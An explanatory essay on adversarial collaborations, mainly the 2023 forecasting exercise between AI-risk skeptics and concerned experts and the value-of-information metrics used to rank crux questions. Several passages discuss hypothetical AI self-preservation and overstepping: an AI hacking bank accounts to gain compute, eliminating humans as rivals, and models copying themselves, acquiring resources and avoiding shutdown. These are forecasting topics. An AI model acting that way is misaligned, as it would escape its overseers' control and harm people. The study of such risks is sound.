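The Cogitate Consortium tested two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when regions at the front of the brain help broadcast information about it across the brain. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is the ability of a network to influence itself as a unified whole, and its proponents think the relevant network is mainly at the back of the brain.

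Proponents of both theories helped design the experiment and agreed in advance on what would count as passing or failing. Neutral researchers collected and analyzed the data. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), 256 people looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The researchers measured blood flow in some participants' brains and magnetic fields in others'. They also recorded from electrodes inside the brains of epilepsy patients.

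Workspace proponents had predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when an image appeared and another when it disappeared. The researchers found strong responses in the relevant frontal regions when the images appeared, but in the main analysis none of the 655 electrodes there detected the predicted pair of bursts. The strong responses to the images' appearance make weak equipment an unlikely explanation.

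Proponents of integrated information theory had predicted that activity at the back of the brain would last as long as the image did, and some of it did. They had also predicted sustained synchronization between areas there, which the researchers didn't find. This failure is harder to interpret, because only twelve electrodes were in the early visual areas involved in the prediction.

The consortium declined to name a winner and let each side write its own interpretation. Supporters of integrated information theory conceded that their prediction about synchronization had failed, but thought the results supported their overall claim about the back of the brain. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a 2026 paper, reports that workspace proponents also published their own interpretation. The paper blames limits in the measurements as much as the theories.

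Both sides could do this because the experiment tested predictions about where and when brain activity should occur. Each theory also has a mathematical or computational core, which is much harder to test directly. As Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge, a theorist could give up a claim about location and keep the core. In CFAR's terms, the predictions were not cruxes for the theories, even though both sides had agreed to the test.

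The fiercest dispute came from outside the collaboration. The New York Times (2025) reports that Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist with his own theory, reviewed the paper for *Nature* and doubted that it tested the theories meaningfully. In September 2023, he and others published an open letter with 124 signatories that called integrated information theory pseudoscience and argued that the experiment had not tested its fundamental claims. The theory's supporters replied that the letter "had much fervor and little fact." These critics had not agreed to the test, so its rules did not bind them.

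Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who praised the study, thought the best result to hope for was that "other people may change their minds." Kahneman's view of the opponents leads to the same conclusion. A collaboration could leave both sides unmoved and still help a student decide which theory to work on. But Lau saw no sign that the results had harmed either theory, and nobody appears to have measured whether onlookers changed their minds.

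Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, plan further tests of the two theories in monkeys and mice. Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, describe part of another collaboration, which compares integrated information theory with two different rivals. Its theorists make a prediction for every experiment and record their confidence in it, so a failed prediction counts for more if the theorist was sure of it. They also want to wait for all the results before judging any theory. This makes it harder to explain away a single failure, though it also means that no one has to change their mind until then.

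### Using AI to organize the dispute

In June 2026, Mellers and colleagues reported a collaboration in which the two sides moved closer together. People tend to overestimate the share of minority faces in a display, and the two sides disagreed about whether they overestimate it even more when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority in their own community.

Large language models extracted the competing claims, identified the central disagreements and proposed initial experiments. The researchers refined the proposals into two preregistered experiments, which varied the ethnicity of the faces and of the participants' communities. People overestimated the share of minority faces, especially when the group was also a minority where they lived. After both camps saw the results, their confidence in the key hypotheses converged.

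The AI may have saved work and made the process seem fairer, but the study had no comparison group working without it. The collaborators may also have converged because their question was much narrower than a theory of consciousness and its answer was harder to reinterpret.

### Data the opponents can collect themselves

In all of these disputes, the opponents could collect relevant data before the project ended. When a result surprised Kahneman or Hertwig, he could propose another experiment and see its result. The two camps in the dispute over minority faces could get an answer clear enough to bring them closer together.

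People who disagree about extinction by 2100 can't do this, even if they run experiments on today's AI systems. The participants in the 2023 exercise had eight weeks to exchange arguments and existing evidence. They could only forecast most of the future events that might change their minds, and how they would react to them.

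## How was the 2023 exercise run, and how far did forecasts move?

The 2023 exercise grew out of an earlier attempt to get forecasters and experts to persuade each other. From June to October 2022, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people estimated the chances of disaster from AI, nuclear war, disease and other causes. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on one or more of these risks. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward it, so the institute offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted what other participants would forecast.

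The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI. Their median forecasts for 2100 were:

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* is the source for the all-cause figures. The AI figures come from Rosenberg and colleagues, and the experts in those figures are AI specialists.

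Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially moved the other. They think this would be puzzling if the participants had been ideal reasoners weighing weak evidence about the future, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk of being proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall on 38 nearer-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Their short-range records therefore don't show which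 group to believe about 2100.

Rosenberg and colleagues collected several complaints from readers who thought the tournament hadn't given the arguments a fair hearing. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the case for AI extinction risk, and that a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb it. Peter McCluskey, a participant, noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise. Another participant, Damien Laird, thought his team commented less as the months went by.

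Other participants described similar problems in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. One recalled that feedback on a forecast often took more than a week to arrive, by which time they had forgotten their reasoning. Another had wanted to set up calls because written comment threads seemed a poor way to explore such complicated disagreements. According to the same discussion, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which concern about extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

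### Who took part in 2023

For the follow-up, the institute chose fewer people, limited the discussion to AI and gave participants more help. It picked the eleven skeptics from the 2022 tournament. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. All had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%, and they had impressed the researchers or other participants with their reasoning and willingness to cooperate.

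For the concerned group, the institute looked for people it expected to give at least a 10% chance of existential catastrophe. It started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety work, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Several of these people had strong public records of forecasting near-term events.

Choosing people for their disagreement greatly widened the gap. In 2022, the AI experts' median forecast for extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'. In 2023, the two groups' starting medians differed 250-fold, on a slightly broader question. The labels "concerned" and "skeptic" described some participants only loosely. Three members of the concerned group began at 10% or below, and two skeptics began above 1%. Many skeptics considered themselves worried about AI, and one said that "for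 us a 1% risk is a high risk."

Open Philanthropy paid for the exercise. Its staff recommended or approved the experts in the concerned group and suggested some of the skeptics' reading. Under the rules, a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers would decide, if necessary, whether AI had caused a catastrophe. These arrangements helped the skeptics hear a strong version of the opposing case, but they also mean that the concerned group came largely from one intellectual network and can't be treated as representative of AI researchers in general.

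### Eight weeks of argument

The institute asked participants to work three to ten hours a week and paid them by the hour. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Before the discussions began, the skeptics read *Most Important Century*, an essay series by Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky. Most of them also attended three question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk. The institute did not describe a similar program to teach the concerned group the case for skepticism. If the design made it easier for one group to change its mind, it was probably the skeptics.

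Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with one member of the other group. The two summarized each other's views and then looked for possible cruxes, much as Ingrid and Ben did. Staff moderated about 35 of these calls, each an hour long. On that schedule, a participant would have talked to about four of the eleven people in the other group.

Most of the discussion was in writing, on a forum the institute had set up. Moderators started threads on the main areas of disagreement and stepped in a few times when people became combative. One exchange shows how the moderators tried to turn an argument into a forecasting question. A skeptic, whom the institute calls Blake, wondered why an immortal AI that wanted to kill everyone would hurry. A moderator replied that an AI trying to gather as many resources as possible would lose some of them every year as the universe expanded, and that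 it might also want to eliminate humans before they could build a rival.

Blake accepted that such an AI was possible but doubted that anything so intelligent would be so single-minded. A week into the exchange, the moderator asked whether Blake would worry more if a deployed AI hacked into bank accounts to buy itself more computing power. A second moderator pointed Blake to a new question about whether evaluators would find that AI models could acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Blake and the moderator still disagreed about what a superintelligent system would want, but they were now discussing something people might observe by 2030.

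Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Every two weeks, the staff picked about eleven of the best and turned them into questions, and participants spent about ten minutes forecasting each one. The most promising of these 33 questions led to four additional, carefully worded questions, which participants spent about an hour on. Forecasting all 37 questions at the suggested pace would have taken nine and a half hours, so most participants had far more time for reading and argument than for the crux questions.

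### How far the forecasts moved

The participants forecast the ultimate question at the start and could revise their answers throughout. Rosenberg and colleagues report these results:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics' median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Skeptics' mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned group's median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned group's mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Six people in the concerned group lowered their forecasts, and nobody in it raised theirs. If each of the six had been equally likely to go up or down, the chance of all six going down would have been 1 in 64. The fall is therefore unlikely to be random, though something other than the discussions could easily have caused it.

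The skeptics didn't move in a consistent direction. Five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, one made no change, and one forecast rose only because the skeptic corrected a typo. Their median rose slightly while their mean fell, because the mean depends mostly on the few highest forecasts. One skeptic's drop from 3% to 2% outweighed all the other skeptics' changes combined.

Whether this counts as convergence depends on the scale. The gap between the two medians shrank from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, a fall of about 20%. In log odds, the gap shrank by only about 8%. The median skeptic's odds would have had to double 8.4 times to match the concerned median at the start, and 7.7 times at the end. The gap between the group means fell by 16% in percentage points and only about 2% in log odds. All four percentages are calculated from the published medians and means, and are not the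 institute's own figures.

Each group's share of the narrowing between the medians also depends on the scale. In percentage points, the concerned group accounts for almost all of it, since the skeptics' median rose by only 0.02 points. In log odds, that rise accounts for nearly two-fifths of the narrowing.

The logarithmic figure is the right one for judging persuasion, and by that measure the two sides closed about a twelfth of the gap between them. A drop from 25% to 20% still matters for setting a safety budget, because it cuts the expected harm by a fifth.

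Changing the question narrowed the gap in log odds more than eight weeks of discussion did. The institute also asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median skeptic said 1% and the median concerned participant said 32%. The skeptic's odds would have to double about 5.5 times to close that gap, which is fewer doublings than for existential catastrophe, although the gap is wider in percentage points.

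### The reasons people gave

Each group had eleven people, so its median was the sixth-highest forecast. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20% because one participant changed their forecast from 25% to 20%. Without that change, the median would have stayed at 25%. The skeptics' median likewise depended on one person's move from 0.10% to 0.12%.

The six concerned participants who changed their forecasts gave these reasons:

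| Start | End | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 55% | An AI might take over without causing extinction |
| 60% | 30% | Growing public awareness made a slowdown more likely |
| 25% | 20% | People took the risk more seriously than expected |
| 22.9% | 17.5% | Early humans' effect on related species looked less bleak |
| 21% | 18% | Regulation in Europe and the United States seemed likely |
| 4% | 2.4% | None given |

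Rosenberg and colleagues classify three of these reasons as responses to policy: growing awareness, people taking the risk seriously, and regulation. The project ran just after the release of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, when governments and the public were starting to react. The participant who halved their forecast mentioned a public statement about AI risk by leading figures in the field.

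The three participants who cited these developments lowered their forecasts by a combined 38 percentage points, out of a total fall of 55 points across the concerned group. The participant who dropped from 60% to 30% accounts for more than half of the 55 points. Most of the fall in the group's mean therefore came from people who credited events outside the project, as did all of the fall in its median.

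The distinction between forecast changes caused by events and those caused by discussions isn't completely clear. The participant who cited regulation described "thinking a bit more deeply" about it after largely leaving it out of their original model. Either the news or an opponent's question may have prompted this.

Only one of the six, the participant who went from 65% to 55%, plainly credited the project. They said the forum and the ten-minute forecasts had made them take other outcomes of an AI takeover more seriously, such as an AI keeping people alive to trade with distant aliens. They now gave a 10% chance to a takeover without extinction. They had become less sure that losing control to AI would kill everyone, which is different from being persuaded that people would keep control.

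Several skeptics became more worried after thinking about the arguments. One went from 0.4% to 1.1%, partly out of concern about a dangerous period when AI systems were gaining power over people but weren't yet clearly superior. The skeptic whose forecast ended at 2% had first raised it after a discussion of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and avoid shutdown. This person later lowered the forecast by more than they had raised it, because they expected regulation to restrict open-source AI and slow the technology. Comparing only their first and last forecasts would hide the effect of the earlier argument.

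Another skeptic started at one in a hundred million. During a call, this person realized they put about a 50% chance on events in the next seven years changing their forecast, almost certainly upward. Under the averaging rule that Alice's forecasts had to obey, the current forecast was too low. The skeptic multiplied it by ten, and later by ten again. This was the largest genuine change in odds in either group, but it did not change the skeptics' median and barely changed their mean.

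Some forecasts changed for reasons that had little to do with AI. One skeptic raised their forecast after noticing that the definition would count a collapse before 2100 that led to extinction much later. They then worked out that the economic threshold implied the death of about 85% of the population, and lowered their forecast again. Another skeptic doubled a very low forecast after seeing that most people's forecasts were higher, citing the "wisdom of the crowds."

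### News, discussion and the missing control group

People's own explanations can't establish how much the discussions mattered. A person may forget which comment gave them an idea, or credit the news because it seems a more respectable reason to change their mind than an opponent's persistence. A control group of similar people could have helped by making forecasts in April and again at the end of May, without talking to the other side in between. If their median had also fallen from 25% to 20%, the news would have been enough to explain the change.

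The exercise had no control group, so its effect on the forecasts could be larger or smaller than the change in the medians. Political reactions to AI may have lowered the concerned group's forecasts independently of the discussions with the skeptics. Rapid progress in AI may also have pushed forecasts up while the discussions pushed them down, leaving a smaller change than the discussions alone would have caused.

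But the remaining gap is so large that it is fairly safe to conclude that eight weeks of organized argument did not bring these 22 people near agreement. If the discussions had brought the two medians close together, the news would have had to drive them apart again by a factor of about 200 in odds, and nothing in the participants' explanations suggests that it did.

### How far the result extends

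It is much less clear what would happen with other people. If the concerned participants had been a random sample of everyone who shares their general outlook, a standard calculation from their final forecasts would put that population's median forecast between 9% and 35%. They were not a random sample, so the range should be even wider.

Forecasts also varied widely within each group. At the end of the project, they ranged from 2.4% to 55% in the concerned group and from one in a million to 2% among the skeptics. The highest skeptic and the lowest concerned participant therefore almost agreed, while the highest and lowest skeptics differed by a factor of 20,000. Comparing only the groups' medians can hide both of these facts.

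Selecting people with extreme views could have either increased or reduced how far forecasts moved. People who give an unusually high or low forecast often give a less extreme one the next time, even without hearing a new argument, which would make the groups seem to converge. But the institute recruited concerned participants who could present their side well, and people who are good at defending a view may be harder to talk out of it. Someone who had never thought much about AI, or who started at 3%, might have moved more than either group did.

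The 2023 exercise addressed many of the complaints about the 2022 tournament, since participants had calls, moderators and a single subject to discuss. In a survey at the end, both groups could summarize the other's main arguments, and most people were satisfied with their opponents. Poor engagement is therefore a less convincing explanation for the lack of convergence, though the typical concerned participant spent only about four hours a week on the project. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open whether people would have moved further with more time, in-person meetings or a smaller group who worked especially well together.

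Very small forecasts can also depend on the format in which people give them. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 results pointed to a survey of the public in which asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk about a million-fold. An institute staff member, speaking personally, expected a weaker effect among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities, and among experts who already had settled views. But even a tiny fraction of the effect in that survey would exceed the difference between 0.10% and 0.12%.

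## How is the strength of a crux measured, and what limits it?

Rosenberg and colleagues used two scores to rank the questions from the 2023 exercise. Value of information (VOI) is how much one person expects the answer to a question to change their forecast of the ultimate question. Value of discrimination (VOD) is how much, on average, the answer should shrink or widen the disagreement between two people.

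Both scores use four probabilities for each person. Participants gave the probability of an AI catastrophe, P(U), the probability that the event in the question happens, P(C), and the probability of catastrophe if it does, P(U|C). The researchers calculated the fourth, the probability of catastrophe if the event doesn't happen, P(U|not C), from the rule that P(U) must equal the average of the two conditional forecasts, weighted by the probability of each condition.

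### How much one person expects to learn

VOI builds on the logarithmic score, a common way to grade forecasts. The score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Zero is the best possible score, and lower scores are worse. With base-10 logarithms, someone who gave 20% to a catastrophe that happened would score −0.70, and someone who gave 28% would score −0.55.

Alice, the imaginary forecaster from earlier, starts at 20% and would go up to 28% if AI showed by 2030 that it could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Once she is at 28%, she expects her new forecast to score better than her old one. It will do better if the catastrophe happens and slightly worse if it doesn't, and the average gain is

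0.28 × log(0.28/0.20) + 0.72 × log(0.72/0.80) ≈ 0.00797

This average gain is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For someone who moves from a forecast of p to a forecast of r, it is

D(r, p) = r × log(r/p) + (1 − r) × log((1 − r)/(1 − p))

If AI doesn't show these abilities, Alice will go down to 15.7%, and the same formula gives 0.00267. VOI weights the two results by how likely she thinks each case is:

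VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

Alice gives the event a 35% chance, so her VOI is 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267 ≈ 0.0045.

That number means little without a maximum to compare it with. Alice would learn the most by asking an infallible oracle the ultimate question itself. The answer would move her forecast to either 0% or 100%, so her expected gain would be the entropy of her present forecast, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is 0.217 at 20%. Her expected gain from the copying-and-shutdown question is 2.08% of that maximum.

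The maximum is much smaller for people who are nearly certain. It is about 0.24 for someone at 25% but only 0.0034 for someone at 0.1%, who expects even the oracle's answer to match what they already believe. Without an adjustment, almost every question would look useless to the skeptics, so Rosenberg and colleagues also report VOI as a percentage of each person's maximum.

These percentages can make a good question look weak. Suppose someone's forecast is 25%, and they see a one-in-five chance of an event that would lower it to about 6%. If the event doesn't happen, their forecast will rise to about 30%. Asking whether the event will happen is worth only about 5% of the maximum, though most people would call it an important question.

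The choice of formula also affects which questions look best. In the earlier example of a forecaster at 1%, the forced shutdown was about six times as good a crux as the mass killing, measured by the average shift in percentage points. Measured by VOI, it is only about 20% better, because the logarithmic score gives much more weight to rare events that would greatly change the forecaster's mind. A rare event still has to be extremely alarming to score as well as a more likely one.

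Even a question about a serious subject can have no value of information (VOI). In the example that accompanies the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* data, a skeptic called Eve puts the chance of catastrophe at 3%. She gives a 15% chance that, before 2030, at least half of the ten costliest cyberattacks will rely on AI and some security breach will kill or injure at least a hundred people. If both happened, she would still put the chance of catastrophe at 3%, so the question's VOI for her is zero.

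### How much two people should converge

VOD requires a measure of disagreement. For two people with forecasts p and q, Rosenberg and colleagues use the amount each would gain in logarithmic score by adopting the other's forecast, if the other were right. The two gains add up to

disagreement = (p − q) × (logit p − logit q)

where the logit is the logarithm of the odds. The measure therefore multiplies the gap in percentage points by the gap in log odds. For the starting medians of 0.10% and 25%, it is 0.249 × 2.52, or about 0.63.

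VOD is the disagreement between two people today minus their average disagreement after they learn the answer to a question. A question with a positive VOD is a convergent crux, whose answer should bring them closer together, while one with a negative VOD is a divergent crux, whose answer should move them further apart.

The average depends on how likely C is, and the two people may disagree about that too. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two estimates by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which is the square root of their product.

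For example, Blake, a skeptic, gave a 15% chance that METR (which tests AI models for dangerous abilities) or a similar organization would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Yael, from the concerned group, gave it 31.5%. The geometric mean of their odds, 0.176 and 0.460, is 0.285, which corresponds to a probability of 22.17%. Blake's estimate of AI risk would rise from 0.20% to 0.22% if evaluators found these abilities and fall to 0.196% if they didn't. Yael's would rise from 22.9% to 30.5% or fall to 19.4%.

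The other pair in the table, Riley and Claire, considered whether at least three of five well-known AI safety researchers would say by 2030 that their own estimates of the risk had halved. Riley, who was concerned, gave this a 20% chance. If it happened, Riley's estimate of the risk would fall from 30% to 15%, and otherwise it would rise to 33.8%. Claire, a skeptic, gave it a 1% chance and would keep a risk estimate of one in a billion either way.

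| | Blake and Yael | Riley and Claire |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement today | 0.493 | 2.590 |
| If the event happens | 0.696 | 1.237 |
| If it doesn't | 0.401 | 2.939 |
| Combined chance that it happens | 22.17% | 4.78% |
| Average disagreement afterwards | 0.466 | 2.857 |
| Change | 5.35% less | 10.33% more |

Claire's figure is probably a mistake. The only skeptic recorded with a starting forecast that low later said it was a typo and corrected it to one in a million. The correction makes little difference here, since the disagreement would widen by 10.8% with the corrected figure.

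Rosenberg and colleagues convert Blake and Yael's 5.35% into a reduction of about 1.2 percentage points in a gap of 22.7 points. This applies a percentage calculated on one scale to a gap measured on another. Averaging the gaps directly in percentage points gives a reduction of about 1.0 point.

The combined probability creates a more serious difficulty, because neither person believes it. Expected disagreement rises by 0.2% if Yael's 31.5% is used instead, and falls by almost 10% if Blake's 15% is used. Blake thinks evaluators will probably find nothing and that Yael's estimate will then fall. Yael can't expect that estimate to fall on average, and knows that Blake's will barely move. The 5.35% figure is a compromise between their different expectations about whether they will converge.

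VOD can also count a change as convergence when neither side has become more persuaded by the other. In the earlier example, tenfold evidence against a catastrophe leaves the ratio between the two sides' odds unchanged, but their disagreement on this measure falls from 0.63 to 0.08 because both forecasts end up close to zero. Equally strong evidence for a catastrophe would raise the disagreement to 1.92. A convergent crux may therefore be a question whose likely answer reassures everyone, which is useful to know, but doesn't settle who reasoned better.

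### What forecasters can expect of themselves

People sometimes hope for a crux that will probably persuade the other side. Someone with consistent forecasts can expect a crux to bring an opponent closer to their view, but can't expect it to move their own forecast toward the opponent's. If they think the evidence of the next few years will, on average, raise their forecast, they should raise it today, as one skeptic in the 2023 exercise realized during a call.

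The same rule explains why a skeptic at 0.1% can't consistently think a red flag is likely. The chance of ever reaching a higher forecast is at most the current forecast divided by the higher one, so that skeptic can give at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 1% and a 0.4% chance to ever reaching 25%.

The limit is much looser in the other direction. Someone at 25% can, without contradicting themselves, give up to about a 75% chance that their estimate will one day fall as low as 0.1%, as long as they expect to become nearly certain of catastrophe otherwise. So if a skeptic and a concerned person do come to agree, both can think it quite likely that they will agree on a low number, but only the concerned person can think a high number at all likely.

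This is partly why the 2023 exercise couldn't have found questions that the skeptics expected to raise their forecasts much. An open-minded person starting at 0.1% would face the same limit, so the skeptics' low expected movement isn't evidence of stubbornness. The limit also doesn't show that 0.1% is the right place to start.

Concerned participants, however, could expect the skeptics to change their forecasts without contradicting their own beliefs. Rosenberg and colleagues recalculated the skeptics' VOI using the skeptics' conditional forecasts and the concerned group's probabilities of each event. For the question about copying, resources and shutdown, the skeptics' median VOI rose about 120-fold, from 0.00000076 to 0.000091. The researchers suggest that such a large difference is an opportunity for one side to bet that the other will be more surprised than it expects.

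The staff asked participants whose forecasts broke the rule to revise them. Out of 647 sets of forecasts, the staff discarded six that remained contradictory and seven others that implied complete certainty about the catastrophe if the event didn't happen. Four of the discarded sets were for the question of whether the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament would put the risk at 5% or more in 2030.

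A low rate of contradictions is reassuring, but consistency is a weak test because someone can give three mutually consistent numbers and still be wrong about how they would react. Conditional forecasts are also hard to grade, since nobody can check what a person would have concluded from an event that never happened.

### Disagreeing about the event or about what it means

Two people's forecasts can differ because they disagree about whether C will happen or about what would follow if it does or doesn't. To see which disagreement matters more, we can calculate how much of the gap between their forecasts would disappear if the concerned person adopted the skeptic's probability for C and kept everything else the same.

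Rosenberg and colleagues describe an imaginary pair whose disagreement about extinction risk comes almost entirely from whether AI will cause an economic transformation by 2030. One person puts the risk at 1% and the other at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if the transformation happens and very unlikely otherwise, but the first gives the transformation a 1% chance and the second gives it 44%. If the second person came to accept the 1%, their forecast of extinction would fall from 40% to 1.6%. For this pair, the question has 99.3% of the maximum VOD.

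The question about copying, resources and shutdown shows the opposite pattern. The median forecasts differ widely, but the difference explains very little of the gap. The median skeptic gave evaluators a 1% chance of finding these abilities, and the median concerned participant gave them 25%. If someone with the concerned group's median answers accepted the skeptics' 1%, their forecast of the risk from AI would fall only from 23.3% to 22.8%.

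The gap between the two people's forecasts splits exactly into two parts. The part due to disagreement about whether the event will happen equals the difference between their values of P(C), multiplied by the average amount by which the event would raise their forecasts. The rest is due to disagreement about what follows.

| | Imaginary pair | Median forecasts | Blake and Yael |
|---|---|---|---|
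| Chance of the event | 1% and 44% | 1% and 25% | 15% and 31.5% |
| Catastrophe if it happens | 90% and 90% | 1% and 25% | 0.22% and 30.5% |
| Catastrophe if it doesn't | 0.1% and 0.7% | 0.10% and 22.8% | 0.196% and 19.4% |
| Gap in percentage points | 39.0 | 23.2 | 22.7 |
| Share due to disagreement about the event | 99% | 2% | 4% |

The medians in the middle column come from different people, so they don't describe any one person's beliefs. But Blake and Yael are real participants, and their numbers show the same pattern.

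Some of the disagreement about what follows may be only apparent, because Blake and Yael could be picturing different events that would both meet the criteria. But this can't explain most of the gap, because about 86% of the median disagreement comes from the case where evaluators find nothing. In that case there is no ambiguous demonstration to argue about, and the concerned participant would still say 22.8% and the skeptic 0.10%.

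The concerned forecast falls so little partly because a question that resolves by 2030 covers only the first seven of the seventy-seven years in dispute. If evaluators find nothing in the 2020s, that gives a person who expects dangerous AI in the 2040s no reason to feel safe.

Convergence nonetheless depends on disagreement about the event, because VOD can't be positive if two people give C the same probability. Each person's present forecast is the average of their forecasts with and without C, weighted by how likely they think C is. If both people use the same weights, the gap between them in percentage points also averages out to its present size. On the measure that Rosenberg and colleagues use, the expected disagreement then either stays the same or grows. A good convergent crux needs two people who expect different things to happen but would draw similar conclusions from whatever does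 happen.

Rosenberg and colleagues suggest in their conclusion that people who disagree a lot probably won't find any single question that would greatly reduce their disagreement, because "if such a question existed, they would already disagree less." This reasoning is logically invalid, and their own imaginary pair is a counterexample. Those two people are 39 points apart and have a question that would almost certainly bring them together. They still disagree because nobody knows the answer yet.

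The remark is more plausible as a claim about how people behave. If two people found that their whole disagreement was about economic growth before 2030, they could compare evidence about it, and one of them might well change their mind before then. But people can disagree about the near future for a long time. The 2023 participants had eight weeks to discuss what evaluators might find, and their median probabilities still differed 25-fold. They lacked a strong crux mainly because they would have drawn very different conclusions from the same answer.

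### Can interviews produce better questions?

The best questions might also have been missing from the list. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin and colleagues tested a more systematic way to find them. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees gave their probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then described events that would change that estimate, usually one for each of three dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. Each event had to be at least 10% likely given the earlier ones, which excluded alarming but very unlikely events. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

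A team of writers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and the researchers used these forecasts, along with rankings by people familiar with the experts' views, to shorten the list. The same eight then spent about twenty minutes on each remaining question. They also rated ten popular AI questions from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold.

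Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025, so a difference this large would be unlikely if the two sets were equally informative). Among those that resolve between 2050 and 2070, the interview questions were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant. Nine of the thirteen interview questions in the comparison were more informative than all ten popular ones.

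The comparison favored the interviews in two ways. The researchers had picked most of the thirteen questions from a much longer list, partly because those questions had scored well with the same eight superforecasters, while they picked the website questions for their popularity. The popular questions also set a low standard, because people who write questions for these websites usually want to know the answer for its own sake and aren't trying to find the best indicator of extinction.

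The selection probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the one-minute forecasts were a poor guide to the longer ones. The highest-scoring question was about AI causing large numbers of deaths and the authorities responding ineffectively. It had failed the first screening, and the researchers added it back later.

That question was worth an average of 6.34% of the maximum VOI. The next best, about AI systems shutting people out of their bank accounts, elections or other parts of ordinary life, was worth 3.55%, and the best website question was worth 0.28%. The interviews therefore produced much better questions than people usually ask, but even the best one would leave nearly 94% of the superforecasters' uncertainty unresolved. The averages are also sensitive to individual answers. One forecaster who expected to learn a lot from the question about bank accounts and elections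 raised its average considerably, and every question had at least one forecaster who expected to learn little or nothing from it.

All eight superforecasters had taken part in the 2023 exercise and put the risk of extinction below 1%. The ninefold result therefore shows what skeptics would find informative, not whether the questions would bring skeptics and concerned people closer together. McCaslin and colleagues also surveyed eleven concerned experts, but each answered only a few questions.

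One reader asked why these experts thought extinction was more than twice as likely if AI had shut people out of ordinary life than if it hadn't, since such a shock might also push governments to act. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that only four to six experts had forecast each question, so it was wary of reading much into any single number. It added that the concerned group of 2023 had applied similar reasoning to a different warning, in which AI killed large numbers of people.

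The method is expensive, and McCaslin and colleagues recommend writing only one or two questions per interview, perhaps with help from language models. They also asked the superforecasters to consider four of the best questions in combination, with each giving forecasts for all sixteen possible sets of answers. This matters because the value of several questions together isn't the sum of their separate values. A second alarming event may add little evidence for a skeptic if it tends to happen along with the first, or the two may be far more convincing as a pair. The 2023 participants considered only one event at a time, so their scores don't measure how far their forecasts would move if several surprising things happened by 2030.

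## Which questions were cruxes, and for whom?

The question Blake and Yael considered was the one question from the 2023 exercise that stood out as a convergent crux. It was whether METR or a similar organization will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A test that closely simulates real-world conditions would count, so the models don't have to actually escape.

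The median skeptic gave this a 1% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. If the answer turned out to be yes, the skeptics' median forecast of catastrophe would be ten times as high, but the concerned group's would hardly change.

Rosenberg and colleagues matched every skeptic with every concerned participant, giving 121 pairs, and looked for the question that would most reduce each pair's disagreement by 2030. The METR question came first for 49 pairs. The runner-up, which came first for only seven, was whether an AI would write and release better AI-writing software without being asked. The other 65 pairs were spread across 20 more questions.

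The count of 49 slightly overstates how well the METR question did. Participants forecast it twice, once in about ten minutes and once in about an hour, and the total includes 16 pairs for whom the shorter version ranked first. All 22 participants answered the longer version, while as few as five concerned participants answered some of the other questions, so many pairs had fewer alternatives. But the longer version alone still ranked first for 33 pairs.

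Most of the convergence expected here would come from the concerned group becoming less worried after a "no", rather than from both sides moving toward the middle. For Blake and Yael, only a "no" would narrow the gap, since Yael would have seen years of progress without these abilities appearing. Both think a "no" is more likely.

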